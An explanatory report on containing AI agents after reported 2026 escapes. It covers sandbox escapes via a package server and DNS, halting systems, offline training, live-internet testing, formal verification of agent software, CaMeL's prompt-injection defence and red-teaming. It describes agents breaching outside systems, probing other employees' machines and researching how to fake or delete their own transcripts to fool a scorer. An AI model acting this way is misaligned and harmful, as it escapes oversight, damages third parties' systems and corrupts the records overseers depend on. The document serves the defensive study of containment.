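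This requirement is more realistic than requiring flawless software, and engineers can review a design against it before anyone finds a flaw. For each component, they can assume that an agent controls it completely and trace what the agent could reach from there.

But the rule permits an escape that takes two compromises, and July's agents combined several flaws. An agent can also attack the barriers one at a time. Agents gained administrator control of the package server on 26 June and kept it until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. An intruder with more than a week to study the next barrier is much more dangerous than one who has to defeat both at once. The second barrier therefore delays an intruder, which helps only if somebody notices and closes the first breach.

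For this reason, OpenAI made detection part of the architecture. It was adding sensors to the machines and tripwires that imitate something an intruder would want. In another system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit in which it produces text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

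### What existed in August and what came later

The technical report lists these measures under "Changes made", but many were still in progress. OpenAI "is developing" the halting tools, and supporting services "are being" isolated, restricted or replaced. In a blog post on 18 August, OpenAI said it now required stronger sandboxes, and in another on 26 August it said it was implementing them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI set the requirement before doing the engineering, which fits the large number of workloads that were still waiting to move.

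| Requirement | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk code | Required, but many workloads had not moved | One of three barriers around research work |
| Independent network layers | Controls in place for higher-risk work, with outgoing access still being narrowed elsewhere | Frontier training offline, with the whole cluster cut off from the internet |
| Safer supporting services | Some removed, others still being isolated, restricted or replaced | Research systems reorganised for offline work |
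| Network limits that workloads cannot change | Gateways and firewalls in use, with further controls described | No separate update |
| Fast halting | Tools in development, with staff expected to stop dangerous runs | Central system in use, plus an automatic stop if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet |

### Training without the internet

The new controls failed to stop a smaller escape on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task that involved searching sent questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. The unmet requirement was again control of egress through a supporting service, this time DNS, which translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI had misconfigured DNS, and after the escape it added blocks at two independent layers.

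On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its frontier (most capable) models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The November document calls offline training the responsible approach and describes three barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the host computer, and controls at the edge of the network and cloud systems that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

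This is stricter than the August design, which still allowed some research workloads to fetch live pages. It is also simpler to check because there are no permitted outside destinations to review. Any traffic that gets out is a fault, so an automatic system can respond without judging whether it was legitimate.

In its October post, OpenAI calls the work "building an offline world". A model learning to search still needs material to search, so that material has to be inside the boundary. If too much of it is missing, training will include more of the impossible tasks that led agents to probe their surroundings in May.

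The boundary can still fail when a system is offline. The October post reports that OpenAI's own models, when told to attack the boundary, escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet.

### A central way to stop models

In November OpenAI introduced a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing.

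*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI stops a job. A job repeatedly requests output from the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks it as ended, and the engine refuses the job's next request. The refusal can come up to 35 seconds late because the engine briefly relies on cached permissions. OpenAI is working to remove this delay.

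Because the check is in the inference engine, researchers don't have to build an off switch into each program they write. This placement also applies complete mediation to the model's output, since a job cannot get more output without passing the check. A forgotten copy of a model, like the one OpenAI found after July's shutdown, would still have to pass the check if it runs on an engine connected to the system.

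If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the engine refuses requests until the service returns. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. An agent gains nothing by taking Control Room offline, although a fault in it could halt a lot of legitimate research. This rule applies to all frontier research, and OpenAI is extending it to other work.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic system gives the order. In September, monitoring detected the escape within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's policy since August, staff who received the most serious alerts were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The September response seems to have missed that target by a wide margin. If staff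 spent most of the time deciding whether to stop the work, a faster switch would have saved little of it. The automatic stop is probably the more important change for this kind of escape, because it doesn't depend on a person's decision.

Halting a model's output also doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. During the July incident, agents installed code on the package server and on other companies' machines. Stopping the agents would have prevented new commands, but responders would still have had to find and remove that code. A stop system limits how long an escape can grow, and the sandbox and network controls have to handle what it can't.

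### Where the research boundary ends

OpenAI divides a model's lifecycle into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. Isolation and monitoring are the main protections only in the first stage, research.

In the second stage, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and parts of its internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can directly affect the systems on which the company develops and runs its products. The main protections become the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of staff using Codex to see how the model tends to behave. The third stage is release to customers, some of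 whom may deliberately try to make the model cause harm.

Containment is therefore strictest when the developer knows least about a model, and it loosens as evidence accumulates. This order is sensible, but it relies heavily on the review between research and internal use, because a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards would gain access to the company's own systems once it passed that review.

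### What the pauses cost

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned RL runs stayed on hold. A significant number of workloads for Astra, OpenAI's next major model, also had to wait until engineers had moved them to the new environment. Engineers moved safety and alignment work first.

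One misconfigured service caused the September escape. The escape led to another pause, this time in the training and evaluation of the most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

OpenAI has not given a total cost for these measures. It refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and says that it moved staff from other work to security and safety. Its only specific figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. Containment itself requires further effort, including rebuilding services and supplying material for offline tasks.

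These figures come from a company with an interest in showing that it took the incident seriously. They still weaken the objection that strict containment slows research, because OpenAI's looser arrangements also caused delays, which came without warning.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, including containment in the laboratory, even if it never plans to release the model.

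One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is by being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human help. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes this definition and reports that OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level.

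OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the threshold. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to workloads involving Astra or its specialised cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. Astra was the first model the company placed at this level.

The threshold did not help in July because OpenAI had not designated either of the models involved as Critical. Their conduct looked much like the definition, however, so the experts in Fortune's article thought the company might already have crossed its own threshold. OpenAI has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and it does so with safeguards switched off. If strict containment begins only after the result, the riskiest test takes place under the weaker rules.

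OpenAI has partly dealt with this. Since August, its strictest requirements have applied to all cyber-related workloads, whichever model they use. Offline training now covers frontier models in general, regardless of test results. Both changes base containment on what a model might be able to do. The threshold can still tighten the rules for work that would otherwise count as ordinary.

The halt is also weakly worded. It lasts until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and specifying a safeguard takes much less time than building it. In August the company went further and held workloads back until they had moved to the new environment. But some Astra training and evaluation continued, and outsiders could not check which workloads met the requirements. The framework is a voluntary commitment, although Fortune notes that EU law requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind.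 According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August.

### Whether realistic tests need the live internet

Attackers use the internet, so a model cut off from it may do worse in a test than it would in an attacker's hands. Irregular, a company that tests models for leading AI developers, makes this case in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, calling controlled internet access "at times critical for realistic evaluations" while accepting that it may let models go beyond their boundaries. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that measuring a model's abilities means getting as close as possible to the real threat.

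This objection matters for containment as well as measurement, because if an offline test underestimates a model, the model may stay below a threshold and get weaker safeguards than it needs.

Other specialists want full isolation. In TechCrunch's *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk*, Stella Biderman, who heads the research nonprofit EleutherAI, recommends an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any other. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, wants to eliminate network routes from the sandbox to the internet. Connecting sandboxes would also reverse a generation of practice at technology firms, which have isolated them so that whatever they are testing can't harm anyone outside.

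Irregular's own incident shows how hard it is to supervise live internet access. In one test, models had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular had checked the company's name but missed a little-known real domain that matched it. According to OpenAI (2026), the test was meant to be offline, and the models were told it was, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Some models attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the test.

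Fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations went wrong in this way, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring was little help because most detection tools also flag the attacks that a hacking test requires. Anyone who replaces isolation with monitoring has to find one misdirected attack among thousands of legitimate ones. Checking domain names in advance is not enough either, because people register new ones all the time.

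Because Irregular's connection was a mistake, the incident is weak evidence about whether deliberate access is worth the risk. UK AISI's tests are more relevant because the institute deliberately gave agents live access so that they could find their own tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Both involved real outside services, and neither was necessary to complete the task. The institute learned that agents would involve outside services in an exercise that was supposed to stay inside a simulated network, which an offline test could have missed. But the owners of those services had not agreed to take part.

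Many tests probably don't need a live connection. A store inside the boundary can supply software and documentation, and simulated companies can serve as targets. These substitutes are less convincing when a test depends on services that change or respond in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

OpenAI's three stages offer a partial compromise. Models run offline while their safeguards are off, and have internet access in internal use, when the safeguards are on. No stage includes the combination that worries Irregular, a model with internet access and no safeguards. Criminals could create such a model by removing the safeguards from a capable one that anyone can download.

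Isolation is still the better default, although an offline test is an imperfect substitute in that case. A developer that tests offline can allow for some underestimation by applying strict containment at a lower measured level of ability. That burden falls on the developer, whereas a live test that goes wrong harms other people's systems. Any exception to isolation would need to address a specific question that simulation can't answer, and to include a check on each outgoing request as well as on its destination. In August OpenAI promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access, and Irregular promised a white paper on safe practice.

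## Proving that the boundary holds

The package server that gave OpenAI's agents a way out in July 2026 had flaws that its developer did not know about. Testing can miss such flaws because it covers only the cases somebody tries, whereas formal verification covers every case the specification describes. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and another program, the proof checker, confirms each step.

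Moon and Varshney applied this method to agent software. They know of no earlier proof of this kind for an agent framework. The proof covers the software and assumes nothing about how the model behaves.

### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney assume only that the AI's output is a typed action, meaning one value from a fixed set of possible values. Each value consists of a kind of action and its details, such as "read a file" and the file's path.

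The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The Dafny code represents the AI as a method (a named piece of code that returns a result) with nothing inside it. Because the method is empty, the verifier has to allow for it returning any action of the right type, in any order, which verification engineers call havoc.

A proof that succeeds under havoc holds for both a well-trained model and one that an attacker has hijacked. It would also hold for a far more capable model, because that model would have to choose from the same actions.

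### Two actions in PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney's example is PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines of code. A PocketFlow program is a graph whose nodes are pieces of work. When a node finishes, it emits an action that determines which node runs next. The dispatch loop is the code that follows these connections between nodes. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop, with much more code around it.

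The verified loop accepts four kinds of action and enforces three rules. The agent may read files only inside a workspace folder, call only the tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps.

Suppose the workspace is `/work` and the AI sends a request to read `/work/notes.txt`. The loop confirms that the path is inside the workspace, produces a read event and adds the path to its record of files read. If the request is for `/home/keys.txt` instead, the loop produces an event with no effect, so the file stays closed and the record does not change.

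The state before a step, *s*, includes the records of files read and tools called and the number of steps taken. The AI chooses an action *a*. The agent software responds with a boundary event *e*, which is what actually happens at the boundary, and moves to a new state *s′*. The policy is a predicate Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that is either true or false of each step.

For PocketFlow, Π is true of a read event if the path is inside the workspace, of a tool call if the tool is on the allowlist, and of an ordinary step if the agent is still within its limit. Π is always true of an event with no effect. Both requests above therefore satisfy the policy. The request for the keys was forbidden, but the software did nothing in response.

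The method works because it separates actions from events. The AI controls the action *a*, but the agent software controls the event *e*, and the policy restricts what the software does in response to any request.

### Connecting a simple model to the program

It is hard to prove anything directly about a working program because it contains many details that have nothing to do with the policy. Moon and Varshney therefore describe the software twice. Their abstract model is a simple machine that contains little beyond what the policy mentions. Their implementation is a more detailed machine that follows the real dispatch loop and also keeps a history of the run. They prove that the model is safe and that the implementation refines it, meaning that every step of the implementation corresponds to a step of the model.

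Let *m* be a state of the model, *f* one of its events and Πₘ its policy, while *s*, *e* and Π belong to the implementation. Both machines receive the same actions *a*. A relation *R* pairs model states with the implementation states they represent, and a relation *Q* does the same for events. A refinement has to meet three conditions:

- **Matching start:** (*m*₀, *s*₀) ∈ *R*. The two machines begin in corresponding states.
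- **Matching steps:** Suppose (*m*, *s*) ∈ *R*, and the implementation can respond to *a* by producing *e* and moving to *s′*. Then the model can respond to the same *a* by producing some *f* and moving to some *m′*, with (*m′*, *s′*) ∈ *R* and (*f*, *e*) ∈ *Q*. In words, everything the implementation does has a counterpart in the model.
- **Preserved safety:** For every matched pair of steps, Πₘ(*m*, *a*, *f*, *m′*) ⇒ Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*). If the model's step obeys the model's policy, the implementation's step obeys the real one.

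Without the last condition, *Q* could pair the model event "read a file in the workspace" with the real event "read any file". The steps would still match, but a safe step in the model would no longer guarantee a safe step in the implementation, so the proof would fail.

### The soundness theorem

Both machines must have some response to every action in every state. The theorem then makes two assumptions:

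- **The model is safe under havoc.** For every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … and every run of the model that can result, Πₘ(*m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*.
- **The implementation refines the model.** It meets the three conditions above.

The conclusion is that Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step of every run of the implementation, whatever AI chooses the actions.

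The proof is by induction: it shows that the runs correspond at the start and that each step preserves the correspondence. Take any AI and any run it produces. The matching-start condition gives a model state *m*₀ that corresponds to *s*₀. Suppose the two runs correspond up to step *i*, so that (*m*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) ∈ *R*. The AI chooses *a*ᵢ, and the implementation produces *e*ᵢ and moves to *s*ᵢ₊₁. By the matching-steps condition, the model can respond to the same action by producing a corresponding *f*ᵢ and moving to a state *m*ᵢ₊₁ that corresponds to *s*ᵢ₊₁. The runs therefore correspond at step *i* + 1 and, by induction, at every step.

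This builds a complete run of the model from exactly the actions the AI chose. The model is safe for every sequence of actions, so Πₘ holds at each step of this run. By preserved safety, Π then holds at each step of the real run.

The proof holds even though language models' outputs are partly random, because it covers every possible sequence of actions.

The argument is short, and most of the work is in meeting its assumptions for a real program. Someone has to write the policy, the model and the relations, and then use Dafny to verify that they fit together.

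### Two workflows and four runs

Moon and Varshney used Claude models for most of this work. Their pipeline takes an agent program's source code, produces a specification and a proof, and sends them to Dafny. If Dafny rejects the proof, the pipeline tries to repair it but may change only the proof file, so the repair cannot succeed by weakening the policy.

A language model that has read the code may write a specification that only describes what the code already does, and proving that the code meets that specification would not show that the code is safe. To prevent this, the stage that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template of safety properties, but not the implementation. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier.

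The pipeline was tested on two workflows, an agent that reads files and one that retrieves documents to help it answer questions. Each was run once with the barrier and once without. Dafny proved every final obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. The runs used 1.6 million to 3.4 million tokens, and those without the barrier used 25–56% more than those with it.

Dafny can translate verified code into Python, and the Python version is what runs in practice. Moon and Varshney tested this version with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the translation, but a test that examines the program's own records could miss an effect that left no record.

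The trial shows that the method works on a small framework with four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney say the next test is whether it scales to production frameworks with dozens of kinds and more complicated dispatch rules. Each additional kind adds cases to the proof.

### Checking the specification

A proof checker can't tell whether a specification says anything useful. The pipeline therefore puts each specification through three checks before the final proof:

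- **Resolution:** The Dafny code must be well formed, and Dafny must be able to confirm this within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** The pipeline removes almost all the content from the proof and submits the empty version, which Dafny must reject. If Dafny accepts it, the specification demanded nothing.
- **Discrimination:** A language model inserts a plausible error into the proof, and Dafny must reject that version too. Otherwise the specification cannot separate a faithful model from a faulty one.

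Every path passed all three checks, including paths in one run where an important property had no content.

The failure occurred in the document-retrieval workflow, where the agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list. The template of safety properties had a record of tool calls and a list of allowed tools, but no field for documents.

With the barrier in place, the language model used the tool-call record to represent documents. The names were misleading, but Dafny still had to prove that every document the agent read was on the approved list.

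Without the barrier, the code visible to the language model represented documents and tools separately. The model left the tool-call record empty throughout. Dafny then proved that every recorded tool call was on the allowlist, which is trivially true of an empty record. Nothing restricted which documents the agent could read.

The three checks missed this because they examine the main structure of the proof, not whether each safety property ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that a run can reach a state where the property has something to restrict. This would catch an empty record but not a policy that restricts the wrong thing, so a person still has to read the policy and compare it with what the agent can do.

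### What still has to be trusted

The proof removes the AI from the trusted base, along with its training and prompts. Several things remain:

- the policy, which may leave out something important;
- the relations that connect the model to the implementation;
- the parser and connecting code that turn the AI's raw text into a typed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler;
- the assumption that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified loop.

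Moon and Varshney call the last assumption effect exclusivity, which is another name for complete mediation. The theorem depends on this assumption but does not prove it. If other code lets the agent open a network connection, the proof remains correct but does not apply to that connection. The theorem also does not cover timing leaks or faults in the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox to deal with such problems.

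Even the rule about files depends on code outside the proof. The published theorem guarantees that each recorded path starts with the workspace folder. Such a path can still lead outside the workspace through a link, so other code has to check links, as it does in Cowork.

The policy can also be wrong. Even a perfect proof that Cowork's original egress rule held would not have prevented the leak described earlier, because the rule did not cover accounts.

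### Why a shell command empties the guarantee

If PocketFlow's allowlist included a shell tool, the proof would still establish that the agent called only allowed tools. But printing a file, deleting a folder and uploading a password would all be calls to that tool, so the policy would accept all three.

Inspecting the command's text would add little, because the program's effects happen below the verified interface, which breaks effect exclusivity. Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee for a general shell is only as good as the restrictions on that shell.

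The method therefore suits an agent with a small set of specific functions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund below a fixed amount. The developer of such an agent can say exactly what each action does. The method helps much less with products like Codex and Claude Code, which are useful largely because they can run whatever commands a project needs. Splitting the shell into narrow functions would strengthen the guarantee, but the developer would have to decide in advance what the agent will need.

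### Sandboxes can be proved too

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers tested cases, a distributional one covers inputs drawn from a stated range of conditions, and a universal one covers every action the AI could choose. In their ranking, sandboxing gives an empirical guarantee, methods that act on the AI give at most a distributional one, and only containment verification gives a universal one.

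The ranking is fair to the sandboxes that most developers use but too pessimistic about sandboxes in general. The operating-system kernel seL4 is a well-known counterexample. Since 2009 it has had a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. The proof has to hold for any system call a program might make, so programs are treated much as Moon and Varshney treat the AI. Later proofs showed that a suitably configured seL4 system prevents one program from changing another's data without permission.

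Moon and Varshney cite seL4, but only to point out that its proof also leaves out hardware faults. A sandbox built on seL4 could reach their highest level for keeping programs apart. It would have a trusted base too, including the hardware and the configuration that sets who may access what. "Empirical" describes how engineers have built most sandboxes, not the highest level a sandbox could reach.

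A verified kernel would also help with shell commands. PocketFlow's loop handles named tools and cannot follow what happens inside a shell command, but a kernel receives the system calls from any program the command runs. It can therefore confine code that nobody has read, though it cannot determine whether a refund is fair.

seL4 is a microkernel and leaves most of an operating system's work to programs outside the kernel, but a coding agent needs file systems, network software and ordinary developer tools. Engineers could run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4, and an agent that took over Linux would still have to get past the verified kernel. But the code that passes approved traffic to the outside world would need its own proof, or at least careful review.

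The kernel's small size was essential to verifying it. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, which helps explain why companies rarely tried to verify larger systems this way.

### CaMeL, AgentSpec and VeriGuard

Three systems from 2025 also place checks outside the model, but they check different things.

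CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues, is a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools and cannot instruct the planner. An interpreter, which is conventional software, carries out the plan.

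This division protects the plan but not the data that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to a colleague, whose address is in a document that an attacker has altered. The agent would follow the user's plan and still send the report to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The policy can block the email if the address is not among the report's permitted readers.

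*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an ordinary sandbox that permits email will also let an injected instruction send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL's rules, unlike the sandbox's, can take into account where the message's contents came from.

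The strength of the guarantee depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the interpreter's reliance on Python because features such as dynamic typing, which lets a variable hold different kinds of data during a run, make programs hard to analyse in advance. This prevents strong guarantees about where information flows, so the paper recommends a purpose-built language.

AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun, defines rules in a special-purpose language and monitors whether the running agent follows them. VeriGuard, from Miculicich and colleagues, generates code for a safety policy and formally verifies that code. Moon and Varshney contrast their own approach with AgentSpec, VeriGuard and CaMeL because none of the three verifies the agent software itself.

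A verified policy can still go unenforced if the agent software fails to call the check. Containment verification partly addresses this by proving that the dispatch loop applies the policy to every action it receives, but it still assumes that no effect bypasses the loop.

PocketFlow's three rules do not depend on where data came from. A verified framework that enforced CaMeL's labels would offer more than either approach does alone, but nobody has yet published one.

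### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was its cost. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would change this, because writing proofs suits them unusually well. The proof checker rejects any nonsense a model produces, and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that is itself verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to pass. Kleppmann also expected demand for verification to grow, since people would want proofs about AI-written code instead of having to review it all.

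Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). They also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test calls a library through a small test program, called an entry point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof checker,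 verified them. The project covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

The proofs are about the compiled program that the processor runs, so a compiler mistake could not invalidate them. But Moon and Varshney's proof depends on Dafny's compiler being correct.

The proofs also hold only under narrow conditions. Each program runs as a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux's behavior. The proofs cover the entry points and do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude patched some of the code before proving it. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove.

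Proving that a program never crashes is much easier than proving that it does everything its specification says, so the few weeks spent on 123 libraries and the 20 person-years spent on one kernel are not directly comparable. But attackers commonly use memory errors to take over programs, and a containment system includes plenty of software that has to read whatever an agent produces, such as OpenAI's grading programs and UK AISI's Inspect. Proofs like Anthropic's could remove one way of attacking such software, but they would not stop a proxy that runs without errors from approving the wrong request.

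This work is also starting to extend to agent software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The exercise took a couple of short prompts and led to 16 sets of fixes. Some of the bugs were race conditions, errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. Moon and Varshney's model of PocketFlow leaves out simultaneous operations, so production software may need a richer model.

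Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, think such work is excellent for finding bugs but does not yet establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the empty property in the document-retrieval workflow supports it.

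### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no proof could establish total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They model it as a program *P* that receives the state of the world as input *D* and can act on the world in response.

Under one definition, an AI is containable if a control strategy can stop it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allow it to act otherwise. This requires a function Harm(*P*, *D*) that finishes in finite time and correctly determines whether running program *P* on input *D* will harm humans.

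Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program *T* will eventually stop or run forever on an input *I*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that this yes/no question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every *T* and *I*. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that Harm exists and construct a program called HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then harms humans if *T* stops. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when *T* stops, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether *T* stops, for any *T* and *I*. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

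To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program and that at least one harmful operation is available to it. Containment is meant to make the second assumption false. Suppose the harmful operation in HaltHarm is a command to a power station, and the boundary permits no connection to the station. Nobody has to predict whether *T* will stop, because HaltHarm sends the command only if *T* stops, and the boundary then blocks it. To do this, the boundary only has to compare a destination with a list, which always takes a finite time.

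Their definition of containment is also unusually demanding, because the control strategy must allow everything harmless as well as stop everything harmful. Real boundaries block many harmless actions. An allowlist blocks thousands of harmless websites, and PocketFlow's step limit may cut off an agent that was about to finish. A boundary that is allowed to block some harmless actions doesn't require perfect prediction, though blocking too many would make the agent useless.

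Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs, and a superintelligence would not belong to one. Moon and Varshney instead verify the dispatch loop, which is small and restricted even if the AI that supplies its actions is not.

Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They noted that about 40 machines with only five states had resisted every attempt to prove that they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state problem with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method can exist for machines of every size.

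The argument holds only for harm done through permitted actions. If an agent is allowed to give advice or publish software, a boundary cannot determine in general whether the results will hurt someone.

The argument also applies to any reviewer, human or AI, who tries to predict what an agent will do from its code. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A reviewer who must give a verdict on every program will get some wrong, however capable the reviewer is. A sandbox can run the program without a verdict and check each system call as the program makes it.

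## Testing the boundary and arguing that it is safe enough

A machine-checked proof covers only the software it describes. A containment system also depends on cloud settings, firewall rules and supporting services that staff change from week to week, and developers have to review and test those. Someone then has to argue from the results that the whole system is safe enough to use.

### Four checks on one requirement

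One example of a containment requirement is that agents in a training cluster must not reach the internet. Developers have described four kinds of check relevant to this requirement, and passing each one shows something different.

In a configuration review, a person or a program compares the running system's settings with the intended ones. This can find a connection that somebody left open, which is how models got online in Anthropic's and Irregular's tests. But passing the review shows only that the settings are as intended. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models got out through the package server, although the test environment had not given them direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). A review of the sandbox's own settings would have confirmed that they had no direct access.

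A review is better if the reviewers also ask why each permitted route exists. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the package server, a caching proxy, was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI allowed the access because some tasks needed software packages, but Keirstead could question it without attacking any system.

An automated probe is a small program that regularly attempts something forbidden, such as connecting to an outside address, and raises an alarm if the attempt succeeds. OpenAI said in August that it was adding probes to "regularly pressure-test" its controls. Probes take few resources to run and are good at detecting when somebody has accidentally switched off a barrier. A pass shows only that the barrier still blocks one known attempt by one route. September's escape went through DNS, so a probe that tried only ordinary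 web connections could have kept passing while that route was open.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find unknown weaknesses. The attackers may be people or models. If they get through, they have proved that a flaw exists, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown, as Anderson warned. A long search by capable attackers is still better evidence than a short one. Outsiders who report flaws do similar work without being hired, which is how Anthropic learned about the three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything.

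The fourth check is replay, which repeats a past failure against the current safeguards. In July, OpenAI put a model back into a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved before, this time with a new monitoring system. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, started exploring other live machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. "Low-severity" seems too generous for this case, even though it did little harm, because a boundary is meant to stop an agent from trying to get into other people's machines.

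OpenAI has also run safeguards over recordings of the July incident and reports that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is a weaker test than putting the model back in the environment, because an agent in a recording cannot react to being blocked and try something else. OpenAI also used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour, so good results on the recordings may partly reflect tuning on the same cases.

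Replay also needs accurate records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how agents in July researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had found the answer. This is a practical reason for the old requirement that logs be accurate, and for writing them somewhere the agent cannot reach.

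### What a run of clean tests is worth

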